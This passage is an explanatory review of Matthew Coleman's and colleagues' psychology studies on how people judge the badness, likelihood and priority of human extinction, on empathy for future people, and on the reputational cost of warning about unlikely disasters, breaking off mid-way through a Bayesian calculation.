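# Matthew Coleman's research on beliefs about human extinction and the reputational cost of warning

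## Earlier research on extinction and Coleman's studies of concern for future people

Matthew Coleman is an experimental psychologist at Harvard University who studies how people think about future generations, large risks to society and charitable giving. He has a bachelor's degree in neuroscience from Tulane University and a doctorate in psychology from Northeastern University, according to Coleman (2025) on Bluesky. He also directs Giving Multiplier, a donation platform that the psychologists Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene created at Harvard, according to the platform's *About us* page. Caviola and Joshua Lewis of New York University regularly write with him about extinction and catastrophic risk, and Geoffrey Goodwin of the University of Pennsylvania has joined some of that work. Coleman has also written about empathy with David DeSteno of Northeastern.

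Philosophers have long argued about how bad human extinction would be and how much a society should give up to prevent it. A few earlier surveys covered when people expected humanity to die out, but psychologists began studying how the public judges extinction morally only in 2019. Coleman's work belongs to the small literature that followed. Some of it deals directly with extinction and disaster, including a 2026 paper on how bad, likely and important people think extinction is, and "Crying wolf", a 2024 paper (first author Caviola) on why people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters. The rest deals with the more basic question of how much people care about anyone who will live after them.

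### Expected value and Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the philosophical case for preventing extinction relies on expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, illustrate it with a choice between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and the certainty of saving one. The gamble saves 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 lives in expectation and the certain rescue saves 1, so expected value theory recommends the gamble, even though it has a 90% chance of saving nobody.

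By the same multiplication, cutting the chance that 8 billion people die by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The number is vastly larger if we also count the people who would otherwise have lived later. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could hold 10^16 lives of normal length. One millionth of that is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Whether to count those lives is a separate moral question, because expected value theory takes the values of outcomes as given. The argument for putting extinction above other problems depends heavily on the answer.

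In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Peace is the best and the total war the worst, and Parfit asked which of the two steps between them is the greater loss. Measured in deaths, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as large as the step from there to extinction. With 8 billion people, that is 7.92 billion deaths against 80 million. Parfit nevertheless thought the step to extinction was the greater loss, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild. He also predicted that most people would disagree with him, as Schubert (2019) recounts in a blog post. Writers often repeated that prediction, but nobody tested it for 35 years.

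### The 2019 test of Parfit's prediction

Stefan Schubert, Caviola and Nadira Faber, then all at Oxford, ran the test on 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and Oxford's student body. They first checked whether people think extinction is bad. In a sample of 183 Americans, 78% said it is, and the average answer on how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 out of 7. The same participants were also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, a premise that many philosophers rely on. Their average answer was 4.45, close to the neutral midpoint of 4.

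For the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues changed Parfit's outcomes slightly. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations of its own, with "no catastrophe", and nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. The lesser disaster was a near-extinction catastrophe, one that kills most people but leaves survivors from whom humanity can recover. It killed 80% of people, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and near-extinction or between near-extinction and extinction. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. A participant who only counted deaths would choose the first, because it involves four times as many deaths.

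The default version used only the bare descriptions. Four variants tested explanations for whatever answer people gave to it:

- In the animal version, the catastrophes killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterilization version, they left 80% or 100% of humans unable to have children, and killed nobody.
- In the long-term version, a short text asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe but had no future after the greater one.
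- In the utopian version, humanity, if it survived, went on to live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

The table gives the percentage of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The last column comes from a small additional sample of people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

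| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 85.7 |
| Animal species | 44.3 | 34.6 | – | – |
| Sterilization | 46.6 | 28.8 | – | – |
| Long-term prompt | 50.3 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 76.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 94.6 |

Parfit was right that most people would not share his judgment. Fewer than a quarter of the British participants and fewer than a fifth of the Americans shared it when they saw the plain version. Nearly every variant raised these shares. The exception was the sterilization variant in the American sample, where the rise was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.059).

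Schubert and colleagues explain the pattern by where people direct their attention. Faced with mass death, participants think of the victims, which makes near-extinction seem almost as bad as extinction. In the zebra and sterilization versions, they focus less on victims, so more of them notice what else extinction would destroy. The long-term prompt explicitly reminds them of that loss. The utopian version adds that the lost future would have been wonderful, and a clear majority then agrees with Parfit. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

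The prompt is the best evidence for this account because it changes little else. The zebra version is harder to interpret, because many people value an animal species as a species but value humans as individuals, and they would answer differently about zebras however much attention they paid to immediate harm. The exclusion of participants who gave an unexpected ranking is less of a concern. It removed 17% of the British default group and 22% of the group with the long-term prompt, but even if we count all of them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share of British participants who do find it uniquely bad still rises from 19% in the default version to 39% with the prompt and 67% for the utopian future.

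This finding is from Schubert, Caviola and Faber, not Coleman. The 2026 paper by Coleman and colleagues does not repeat the test, because its participants judged how bad extinction would be without comparing it with a near-extinction catastrophe.

These results show that people will accept Parfit's argument when someone presents it to them, but they are weaker evidence for a government trying to learn what the public wants. A sceptic can point out that participants in an online panel spent a few minutes on a question most of them had never considered, with nothing at stake, and that the panel was not representative of either country. The wording of the variants is also a problem. Telling people to remember that extinction rules out any future, then asking how bad extinction is, comes close to giving them the answer, and the utopian version goes further.

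Schubert and colleagues concede a good part of this. They write that the default answers need not be people's well-considered views, and Schubert calls lay opinion on the matter relatively unstable. They answer the charge that the task measures nothing real with the sample in the last column of the table. If answers to the three-outcome question were unrelated to conduct, people devoted to reducing existential risk should answer like everybody else, but 24 of the 28 in this sample found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The gap is large, but the defence is limited because the researchers found these participants through the Effective Altruism newsletter and related social media groups, where Parfit's argument circulates widely, so many of them may have recognised the question. The result links the answer to membership of a community that acts on it, but does not show whether changing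 an ordinary voter's answer would change what that voter does.

### A long, narrow humanity or a short, wide one

The 2019 experiments also left some doubt about why people value humanity's survival. They may care about the happy lives that extinction would prevent, or they may want humanity to continue for its own sake, however many people that involves. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues with Goodwin and Lewis, describes an attempt to distinguish these motives by asking people to choose between two futures. In the long, narrow future, 1 million people are alive at a time for 300,000 years. In the short, wide one, 1 billion people are alive at a time for 300 years.

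The totals match:

- 1,000,000 people × 300,000 years = 300 billion years of human life
- 1,000,000,000 people × 300 years = 300 billion years of human life

If everyone lives to 75, each future contains 4 billion lives. Participants also had to assume that people would be equally happy in both. A standard utilitarian, who cares only about the total welfare of all people, should therefore be indifferent between them. Participants preferred the future in which humanity lasts longer with fewer people alive at a time. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the welfare this would bring. They planned a follow-up to see whether the reason is that people find their own lives more meaningful when they know humanity will last.

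Participants chose the world of 1 million people because it would last longer, even though it would have lost more than 99.9% of the present population, a greater loss than in Parfit's 99% war. This is surprising given the default result of 2019, when most people gave little weight to what comes after a catastrophe. The most likely explanation is that the poster's question gives the two durations as numbers, side by side, and so has the same effect as the long-term prompt.

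The preference has other possible explanations. People may imagine a planet of 1 million as cleaner and less crowded, and so assume its people are happier, despite being told to hold happiness equal. They may also dislike an end only 300 years away because it feels close to their own descendants, rather than because they want humanity to last as long as possible. Coleman and colleagues give only the direction of the preference in their abstract, without a sample size or an effect size, so the study is best treated as a promising first result.

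### Intertemporal empathy decline

A person can believe that future people matter as much as anyone and still feel less for them. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, published in the journal *Emotion*, Coleman and DeSteno (2024) ran four experiments with 4,698 participants to find out whether this happens and why. They considered two explanations. The first is future anhedonia, an error people make when forecasting their own emotions. They expect a sum of money to please them less if they receive it in a month than if they receive it today. People might make the same error about others, supposing that an injury will hurt a future person less. The second explanation is that people expect the pain to be just as bad but are less troubled by it, a reaction Coleman and DeSteno named intertemporal empathy decline.

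In the simplest experiment, 399 people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging, either in the present year or 25 years later. They rated their own current distress and then how much pain Mary was in. Those who read about the future Mary felt less distress, with an effect size of d = 0.23. The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and psychologists conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. In another experiment, 672 people read about Mary having trouble breathing on a walk, and the effect was d = 0.28.

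Estimates of Mary's pain differed less between the groups, by d = 0.15 and d = 0.14, and neither difference was statistically significant. Coleman and DeSteno conclude that future anhedonia is not the cause. That conclusion is a little too strong on these two experiments alone, because the differences are about the same size and a rough pooling of the two tests gives a combined z of about 2.4, which passes the usual threshold for significance. However, when participants in a supplementary experiment were asked only about pain, there was again no difference. It seems safest to say that people expect future pain to be nearly as bad as present pain, and that any reduction they expect is smaller than the drop in their own distress.

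In the breathing experiment, participants who had pictured a future Mary felt less empathy but gave future people more moral weight. After reading about Mary, participants said how far they agreed that society should value the lives of people born 25, 50 and 100 years from now equally with lives today. The future-Mary group agreed more, averaging 4.33 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.81 for the other group. They were also more willing to treat 300 people in 50 years rather than 3 people now, although participants as a whole still leaned towards treating the 3. Coleman and DeSteno explain this with two opposing effects. Imagining a particular future person draws attention to the claims of future people, but feeling less distress partly offsets the resulting increase in concern. The statistical model behind this explanation was not in their preregistered plan, and the effect they estimate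 for the empathy path is small. Lack of empathy therefore seems to reduce concern for the future without being the main obstacle to it.

The largest experiment tested whether distance in time affects donations. Its 2,448 participants could give any part of $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a real charity that works against air pollution, and keep the rest. Coleman and DeSteno carried out the decisions of five randomly chosen participants. Half of the participants read that donations help people with respiratory illness today, and half that donations help people who will have it 200 years from now. Empathy again fell with distance in time (d = 0.34). Average donations fell from $10.50 to $9.89, or about 6% (d = 0.09).

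Coleman and DeSteno argue that even this small effect adds up, and calculate that it would correspond to 3.8 million American donors giving less. They also report that lower empathy statistically accounts for the drop, but there are two reasons to treat that finding with caution. Participants rated their empathy after choosing their donation, so some may have described feelings that matched what they had just given. Donors may also reasonably doubt that a gift made now will still relieve anyone's asthma in two centuries, even if the charity is described as doing so. That doubt could lower donations without any drop in empathy.

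In the last experiment, 1,179 people read about Mary's breathing trouble in the present, 200 years from now, or 200 years from now with an added exercise. The exercise gave them 30 seconds to picture the scene, including the expression on Mary's face and the sounds she made. People felt less empathy for the future Mary than for the present one, but those who did the exercise felt about as much for the future Mary as others did for the present one. The planned comparison, between the future group without the exercise and the other two groups combined, gave d = 0.40, the largest effect on empathy in the paper. But no group did the exercise for a present-day Mary. Picturing a suffering face for 30 seconds may well raise empathy for anybody, in which case the exercise offsets the effect of distance in time without removing it.

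In Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don't Exist Yet* (2024), Coleman said that philosophical reasoning about the future is important but "will fall short, because we need to address the emotional component as well." The exercise gives that advice some support. The breathing experiment is a reason for caution, because its participants moved towards valuing future lives equally while feeling less. All four samples were American, and Coleman and DeSteno think the decline may be weaker in cultures that put more emphasis on ancestors and on ties between generations.

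### Moral standing and thinking about one's own future

Coleman also co-authored two papers led by Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos. In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 1,652 participants to test whether people include future generations in their moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they take into account. Participants did, but they felt less obligation and concern towards people further in the future, and were less willing to help them. This decline was steeper for people socially close to the participant than for strangers, and steeper for humans than for animals or nature. This may be because concern for strangers and animals starts lower and has less room to fall. Participants who could imagine the future vividly cared more about it, which agrees with the vividness experiment, though here the evidence is a correlation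 between individuals.

The other paper, *A future beyond ourselves* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025), examined whether people who plan carefully for their own old age also feel more responsible for later generations. If they do, encouraging such planning might strengthen that sense of responsibility. The association appeared repeatedly across the paper's studies, which drew on 11,261 American participants. In the pooled results, the habit of weighing the future consequences of one's actions correlated with responsibility for future generations at r = 0.54, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Feeling connected to one's future self correlated with it more weakly, at r = 0.21.

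It is much less clear whether one causes the other. In an experiment with 1,598 people, Law and colleagues asked some participants to write about a sacrifice they had made for their own future, others about how they would be the same person in 25 years, and a control group about their daily routine. Both exercises slightly raised participants' sense of responsibility for future generations (d = 0.16 and d = 0.24). When the team repeated the experiment with 2,674 people, the exercises again changed how participants thought about their own futures, as intended, but no longer raised responsibility. The sacrifice exercise had almost no effect (d = 0.0003), and responsibility was marginally lower in the same-person group than in the control group. Both experiments followed preregistered plans, but the second deserves more weight because it was much larger. One new exercise, in which participants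 wrote about a sacrifice they had made for future generations, did raise responsibility slightly (d = 0.15).

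## How bad, likely and important people think human extinction is

The extinction paper by Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin combines five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford University, first reported all five. *Scientific Reports* published the final version in February 2026. The answers are much older, and the earliest survey took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

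| Study | Date | Country | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American survey | July 2022 | U.S. | 185 |
| City-first experiment | January 2023 | U.S. | 1,000 |
| Chinese survey | February 2023 | China | 143 |
| Expected value training | March 2023 | U.S. | 568 |
| Ranking survey | March 2024 | U.S. | 251 |

All participants came from online panels, which are not random samples of either country. The Chinese data are the weakest. Coleman and colleagues excluded 59 of 202 Chinese recruits (29%) for failing an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the first American survey. A failure rate that high suggests that some of those who passed were not reading closely either. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes plans for nationally representative American surveys on extinction, including questions about trade-offs with other global problems, under a grant that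 runs until 2028.

### Most people think extinction is bad and preventable

About two thirds of participants in each survey said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years (68.6% and 66.1% in the American surveys, 69.9% in the Chinese one). Between 6% and 10% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The figure was higher in the 2019 study, at 78%, but participants could only answer "bad" or "not bad", so undecided people had no neutral option.

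Coleman and colleagues also gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were that it would destroy all human progress, that it would breach a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. The first two go beyond the immediate victims, whom most people in the 2019 experiments seemed to focus on. However, a list reminds people of reasons, much as the long-term prompt did in 2019, so the ratings do not show what participants would have thought of by themselves.

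In the first American survey, 92.4% of participants believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The training experiment asked about a stronger claim, that society can *meaningfully* reduce the risk this century, and 66.9% of participants answered above the midpoint of the scale. In the ranking survey, participants thought governments had the most power to reduce the risk (5.78 out of 7), well ahead of companies (4.87) and ordinary citizens (3.04).

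### Likelihood estimates and required likelihood

The median American estimated the chance of extinction at 5% in both the 2022 and 2024 surveys. The median Chinese participant said 15%. Coleman and colleagues had expected a lower figure in China, because earlier work suggested that people in collectivist societies worry less about technology and are more optimistic about the future. The difference between the countries was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but samples this small could easily miss a real difference. The questions also differed slightly, with Americans estimating the risk over the next 100 years and Chinese participants over the rest of this century.

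Estimates varied widely around these medians. Some participants gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 20.1% in the first American survey and 22.5% in China, while about a quarter in each country put the chance below 1%.

Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to be the very highest priority of governments and society in general. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. 71.4% of American and 64.3% of Chinese participants gave a figure higher than their own estimate of how likely extinction was, so by their own standard it was not likely enough to be the highest priority.

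### Very highest priority, or sixth out of eight

In the same American survey, however, 62.7% agreed that governments and society should make reducing extinction risk their "very highest priority". The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and should spend 11%.

The results of the ranking survey were very different. Participants ranked eight issues by how much society should prioritize them, with 1 as the highest priority. Extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.32. Healthcare (2.63), poverty (2.84), education (3.45), homelessness (4.18) and law and order (5.05) ranked above it, while transportation (5.86) and car crashes (6.67) ranked below.

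The format of the questions explains much of the contrast. A ranking lets only one issue take first place. When an agree-or-disagree question covers extinction alone, a participant can agree that preventing it should be the very highest priority without giving anything up, and would perhaps agree just as readily about healthcare. The income question has the same weakness, because participants did not have to say where the other nine percentage points would come from.

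Some participants contradicted themselves within a single survey. In one sample, 62.7% said that preventing extinction should be the highest priority, and 71.4% said that extinction is not likely enough to be the highest priority, so at least 34% must have said both. It is therefore unwise to cite the 62.7% as public support for putting extinction first.

Sixth place is also a little misleading, because participants' rankings of extinction varied more than those of any other issue, with a standard deviation of 2.73. Random ranking would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.29, so answers clustered towards the two ends of the list. A sizeable minority probably ranked extinction at or near the top, while a larger group put it at or near the bottom.

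### Asking about a city first

The surveys suggest that people rank extinction low because they think it would need to be more likely before it deserved first place. If so, lowering the likelihood they require should raise the priority they give it. Coleman and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment that adapted "unit asking", a fundraising technique in which donors say what they would give to help one person before they say what they would give to help a group. The technique is meant to counter scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of people affected.

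The experiment went as follows:

1. One group imagined a risk that, if it materialised, would certainly kill everyone in a city of one million people this century. They stated the minimum chance at which reducing that risk should be society's very highest priority. The control group skipped this question.
2. Both groups answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world.
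3. Both groups gave prioritization judgments. They weighed extinction prevention against healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on scales from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction prevention).
4. Finally, they estimated how likely extinction was this century.

Participants who thought about the city first had a median required likelihood for extinction of 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. A smaller share of them required a likelihood higher than their own estimate (62.7% versus 75.1%). But the groups' prioritization judgments were similar, averaging 0.64 in the city group and 0.54 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

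Even 9.5% is far higher than strict proportion would suggest. Take someone who requires a 20% chance before a threat to a city of one million becomes the top priority:

- Expected deaths in the city: 0.20 × 1,000,000 = 200,000
- Chance of extinction with the same expected deaths: 200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000

Counting future people as well would lower that chance further.

The participants were not necessarily mistaken, because a risk's priority depends partly on how much of it society can remove, and at what cost. Suppose a government could eliminate the 20% threat to the city, but could remove only a tenth of the 0.0025% risk of extinction. The city programme would save 200,000 lives in expectation and the extinction programme 20,000, so at equal cost the city should come first.

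People can also reject expected value as the right rule. Coleman and colleagues use it as a benchmark but acknowledge others, including theories that allow for risk aversion. Not all of these alternatives favour a high required likelihood, since a strong precautionary principle could put avoiding extinction ahead of everything else. Participants may also believe that society owes more to people who are sick or homeless now than to people who might live later. That belief is reasonable, but it cannot justify the whole gap, because extinction this century would also kill billions of people alive now.

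I would be more confident in calling the required likelihood unstable than in calling it irrational.

 One extra question was enough to halve it.

### Training in expected value

People might also give extinction more weight if they knew how to combine small probabilities with large stakes. To test this, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes training one group to estimate an event's likelihood and harm and work out its expected value. One example involved a volcano that would probably not erupt but could kill thousands of people, so that safety preparations were just worth their cost. Participants then worked through three practice problems with feedback, and 85.4% solved at least two. The researchers then told them to apply expected value reasoning to the questions about extinction. A control group answered the same questions without training.

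The training had no detectable effect on the median required likelihood (22% in the control group, 20% in the trained group) or on prioritization judgments (−0.68 and −0.69), but it lowered the median likelihood estimate from 12% to 5%. As a result, the share of participants who required a higher likelihood than they estimated rose from 60.9% to 77.0%, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

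Coleman and colleagues do not establish why the estimates fell. Participants who had just practised with probabilities may have chosen their numbers more carefully. The training also drew their attention to unlikely events, which may have made small numbers seem more natural.

### Are priorities "relatively fixed"?

Coleman and colleagues suggest that prioritization judgments may be "relatively fixed", so that changing people's other beliefs about extinction has little effect on these judgments. They also offer two other explanations for the training result. Participants may have learned the method without knowing how to apply it to extinction, or they may already have been approximating expected value, so the training taught them nothing new.

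Some independent evidence suggests that probability matters little to these judgments. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, found a correlation of only 0.18 between how likely people thought extinction was in the next 100 years and how much priority they wanted the government to give it. That correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation in answers, although careless or rounded estimates would make any real relationship look weaker.

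The experiments themselves are weaker evidence on this point. Asking about the city moved only about 12% of participants across their own threshold. Even if crossing it raised a person's priority score by a full point, the group's average would rise by 0.12, and the observed rise was 0.10. By a rough calculation, an experiment of this size would detect such an effect only about a quarter of the time. The result rules out a large change among the participants who crossed their threshold, but not a moderate one.

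The training result is also ambiguous, because two opposing effects could have cancelled out. Participants who came to take large stakes more seriously should have given extinction a higher priority, but they also came to think extinction less likely, which should have lowered its priority.

The two experiments also give direct evidence that these judgments can shift. Their control groups used the same scale, came from the same online panel and answered within about two months of each other. Yet the control group in the city experiment averaged +0.54, leaning towards extinction prevention, while the one in the training experiment averaged −0.68, leaning towards current issues. That gap of 1.22 points is about twelve times the difference that the city question made. Coleman and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so the cause is uncertain, but question order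 is a plausible one. Participants in the city experiment set their priorities right after imagining the death of everyone in the world, and before estimating how likely it was. Those in the training experiment estimated the likelihood first, which may have reminded them that they thought extinction improbable.

Earlier results vary in the same way. In the 2019 study, Schubert and colleagues report that participants rated funding for work on extinction risk as more important than funding for areas such as education and health care, with an average of 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Two particular attempts to change people's priorities by reasoning failed, but that doesn't seem enough to call those priorities fixed.

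Coleman and colleagues also list beliefs that might explain the low priority but that they did not measure closely. People may think that society could reduce the risk only slightly, that nobody knows which measures would work, or that extinction is inevitable. They may put relieving present suffering first. The studies asked about extinction in general, and people might answer differently about a specific cause such as a pandemic.

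### How stable is the 5% estimate?

Researchers who asked for the estimate in a similar way have also found figures close to 5%. The 2018 survey found a median of 5% for the next 100 years, but 49 of its 395 participants wrote that they rarely or never thought about extinction, and 79 put the chance at exactly zero.

Coleman and colleagues warn that estimates may depend heavily on wording and that many people struggle with probabilities. They also cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for extinction. This conflicts with their own result less than it seems, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century would still expect it to happen later, if at all.

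Differences in answer format are a more serious problem. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked Americans about extinction within 50 years and had them choose from a list of probabilities, several far below 1%. His median estimates ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, according to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*. Those two extremes came from samples of more than 200 people who answered an identically worded question.

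The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about large risks, found an even bigger gap. When it asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, it gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

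It isn't obvious that either number is what people truly believe. Percentages encourage people to answer with whole numbers, and examples of rare events encourage very small answers. Morris (2023), writing for the institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat small probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about them. In the extinction paper, Coleman and colleagues reason that people might neglect extinction if they thought it extremely unlikely, for example below 1 in 10,000, and they treat the 5% median as evidence against that explanation. If the answers in the "1 in X" format are closer to what people believe, that explanation could still be right.

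Naming a cause in the question can also change people's estimates. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI alone by 2100. Extinction from one cause cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause, so this figure and the ranking survey's 5% cannot both describe the same public's beliefs. The training experiment may show a milder version of this effect. Its question listed nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as examples, and its control group gave a median of 12%, whereas the ranking survey's question named no causes.

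Coleman and colleagues note that the public's estimates are comparable to those of experts, whose median was 6% in a 2022 forecasting tournament. This offers only limited support for the public's estimates, because the tournament's superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accurate prediction, gave a median of 1%, and four months of discussion did not bring the two groups materially closer (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

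Research on apocalyptic beliefs has found a much higher number, though not for human extinction specifically. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive...*, surveyed 1,409 Americans from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and the nonreligious. About a third believed that the world would end in their lifetime. Matthew Billet, the lead author, says in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take "the end of the world" to mean extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilization or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia.

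The survey is more useful for understanding priorities. Each participant read about one kind of global risk, such as environmental or technological risk, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, including martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support such measures, while people who expected a divine power to bring about the end were less willing. These are correlations, and participants did not have to weigh the measures against healthcare or education. Still, they suggest one reason why likelihood estimates might predict priorities so poorly. Someone who expects the end soon but believes God will bring it about can, without contradiction, give it a high probability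 and a low priority.

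## Why people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters

Public beliefs about large risks depend partly on whether the experts who notice those risks speak up. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) argued that scientists who warn of possible catastrophes may face disapproval, both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *Crying wolf*, which reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. They claim that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but large risks because, if the disaster never comes, they expect to be blamed for being alarmist and for the money society spent on precautions.

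Caviola and Coleman share first authorship. Their co-authors are Joshua Lewis and Christoph Winter, who works at Harvard and the Mexican university ITAM. The Global Priorities Institute released the working paper in June 2024, and Caviola's publication list gives no journal for it.

### Why a justified warning usually looks wrong

Suppose an expert correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 1%, and the disaster would be so bad that society should prepare for it anyway. In 99 cases out of 100, nothing happens and the expert seems to have been wrong. Even if the expert correctly warned of 100 unrelated 1% risks over a long career, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the disasters occurred.

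People accept this logic easily when they wear a seat belt, since hardly anyone who arrives safely regrets wearing one. A public warning is different because other people spend money acting on it. If the disaster doesn't come, they have paid for protection they turned out not to need, and they know who warned them.

### The virus study

Caviola and colleagues tested whether fear of blame discourages people from warning about unlikely disasters. They asked 397 Americans to imagine being experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people and do billions of dollars of economic damage. If no virus emerged, the $10 billion would be wasted.

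The case for warning is strong. Even if "millions" means only 2 million deaths, a 5% chance of preventing them would save 100,000 lives on average, at a cost of $100,000 per life.

Half the participants read that their identity would become public if they warned, and the other half read that they would remain anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average likelihood of warning was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame differed more, averaging 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. The researchers told both groups that key decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so participants had little reason to expect a public warning to be more or less effective than an anonymous one.

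Still, 4.56 is above the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant leaned towards warning even in public. "Reluctance" here means a weaker inclination to warn, not a general refusal.

### Unlikely and likely storms

The virus study used a single probability, so it could not show whether unlikely risks are a special case. In the storm study, 539 Americans imagined planning to warn society about an extremely damaging storm and to recommend that the government invest in reducing the harm. Caviola and colleagues varied the storm at random but kept the expected number of deaths nearly equal:

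- Unlikely storm: 1% × 100,000,000 deaths = 1,000,000 expected deaths
- Likely storm: 99% × 1,000,000 deaths = 990,000 expected deaths

Participants could give up a quarter of their monthly income to make the warning anonymous; otherwise, it would be public. When the storm was unlikely, they were more willing to pay (3.67 versus 3.24) and feared blame more (4.39 versus 3.65).

Caviola and colleagues infer that people want to help but that concern for their reputation inhibits them. Answers to the payment question give this some support, because someone who cared only about their reputation would have no reason to pay for a way to warn others without risking it. However, participants in the scenario were already planning to warn, so the question measures how much they would pay to avoid blame but not how many would otherwise have kept quiet.

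The team translated the study into Mandarin and ran it with 381 Chinese participants. These participants were also more willing to pay for anonymity when the storm was unlikely, and they were more willing to pay for it than Americans were, regardless of how likely the storm was. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist country care more about what others think of them, and the Chinese participants were especially concerned about blame.

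Another possible reason is that warning in public can be dangerous in China, even for someone who turns out to be right. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about the illness later named covid-19. Fear of the authorities would make anonymity more valuable whether a storm was likely or unlikely, which fits the result at least as well as collectivism does.

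### Elected policymakers

Because online participants have rarely had to decide whether to warn the public, Caviola and colleagues also recruited 498 elected local policymakers in the United States. The policymakers imagined being the only person who knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue. The threat was either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected loss was again about $1 million either way. They would alert the public through an article in the local newspaper, and chose whether to sign it.

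Caviola and colleagues report that policymakers favoured anonymity more when warning of an unlikely loss than a likely one. The average ratings on a five-point scale were 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one, so higher numbers must mean a preference for signing. On that reading, policymakers leaned towards signing both warnings, but their preference was about a quarter of a point weaker for the unlikely loss. Politicians often benefit from publicity, which may explain why they were so willing to sign. The same team found that AI researchers also worried more about criticism when warning of an unlikely but severe risk.

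### Outcome bias and the reality of blame

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. For example, a bet on a die roll might pay $10 if a four comes up and cost $1 otherwise. Its expected value is (1/6 × $10) − (5/6 × $1), or about 83 cents, so it is a good bet even though it loses five times out of six. Someone who loses and concludes that taking the bet was a mistake is showing outcome bias.

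Caviola and colleagues found that participants considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the risk did not materialise than if it did. A sample of judges and lawyers showed the same tendency, which is more worrying because they regularly have to assess whether somebody acted reasonably on the information available at the time.

The finding has a more charitable reading, though. An observer rarely knows whether the expert's 5% was a good estimate, and the outcome is evidence about that. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the expert is reliable, so the true chance is 5%, or an alarmist, so the true chance is 0.1%. Bayes' rule then gives the following:

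- If the disaster happens, the probability that the expert is reliable rises from 50% to 98% (0.05 ÷ 0.051).
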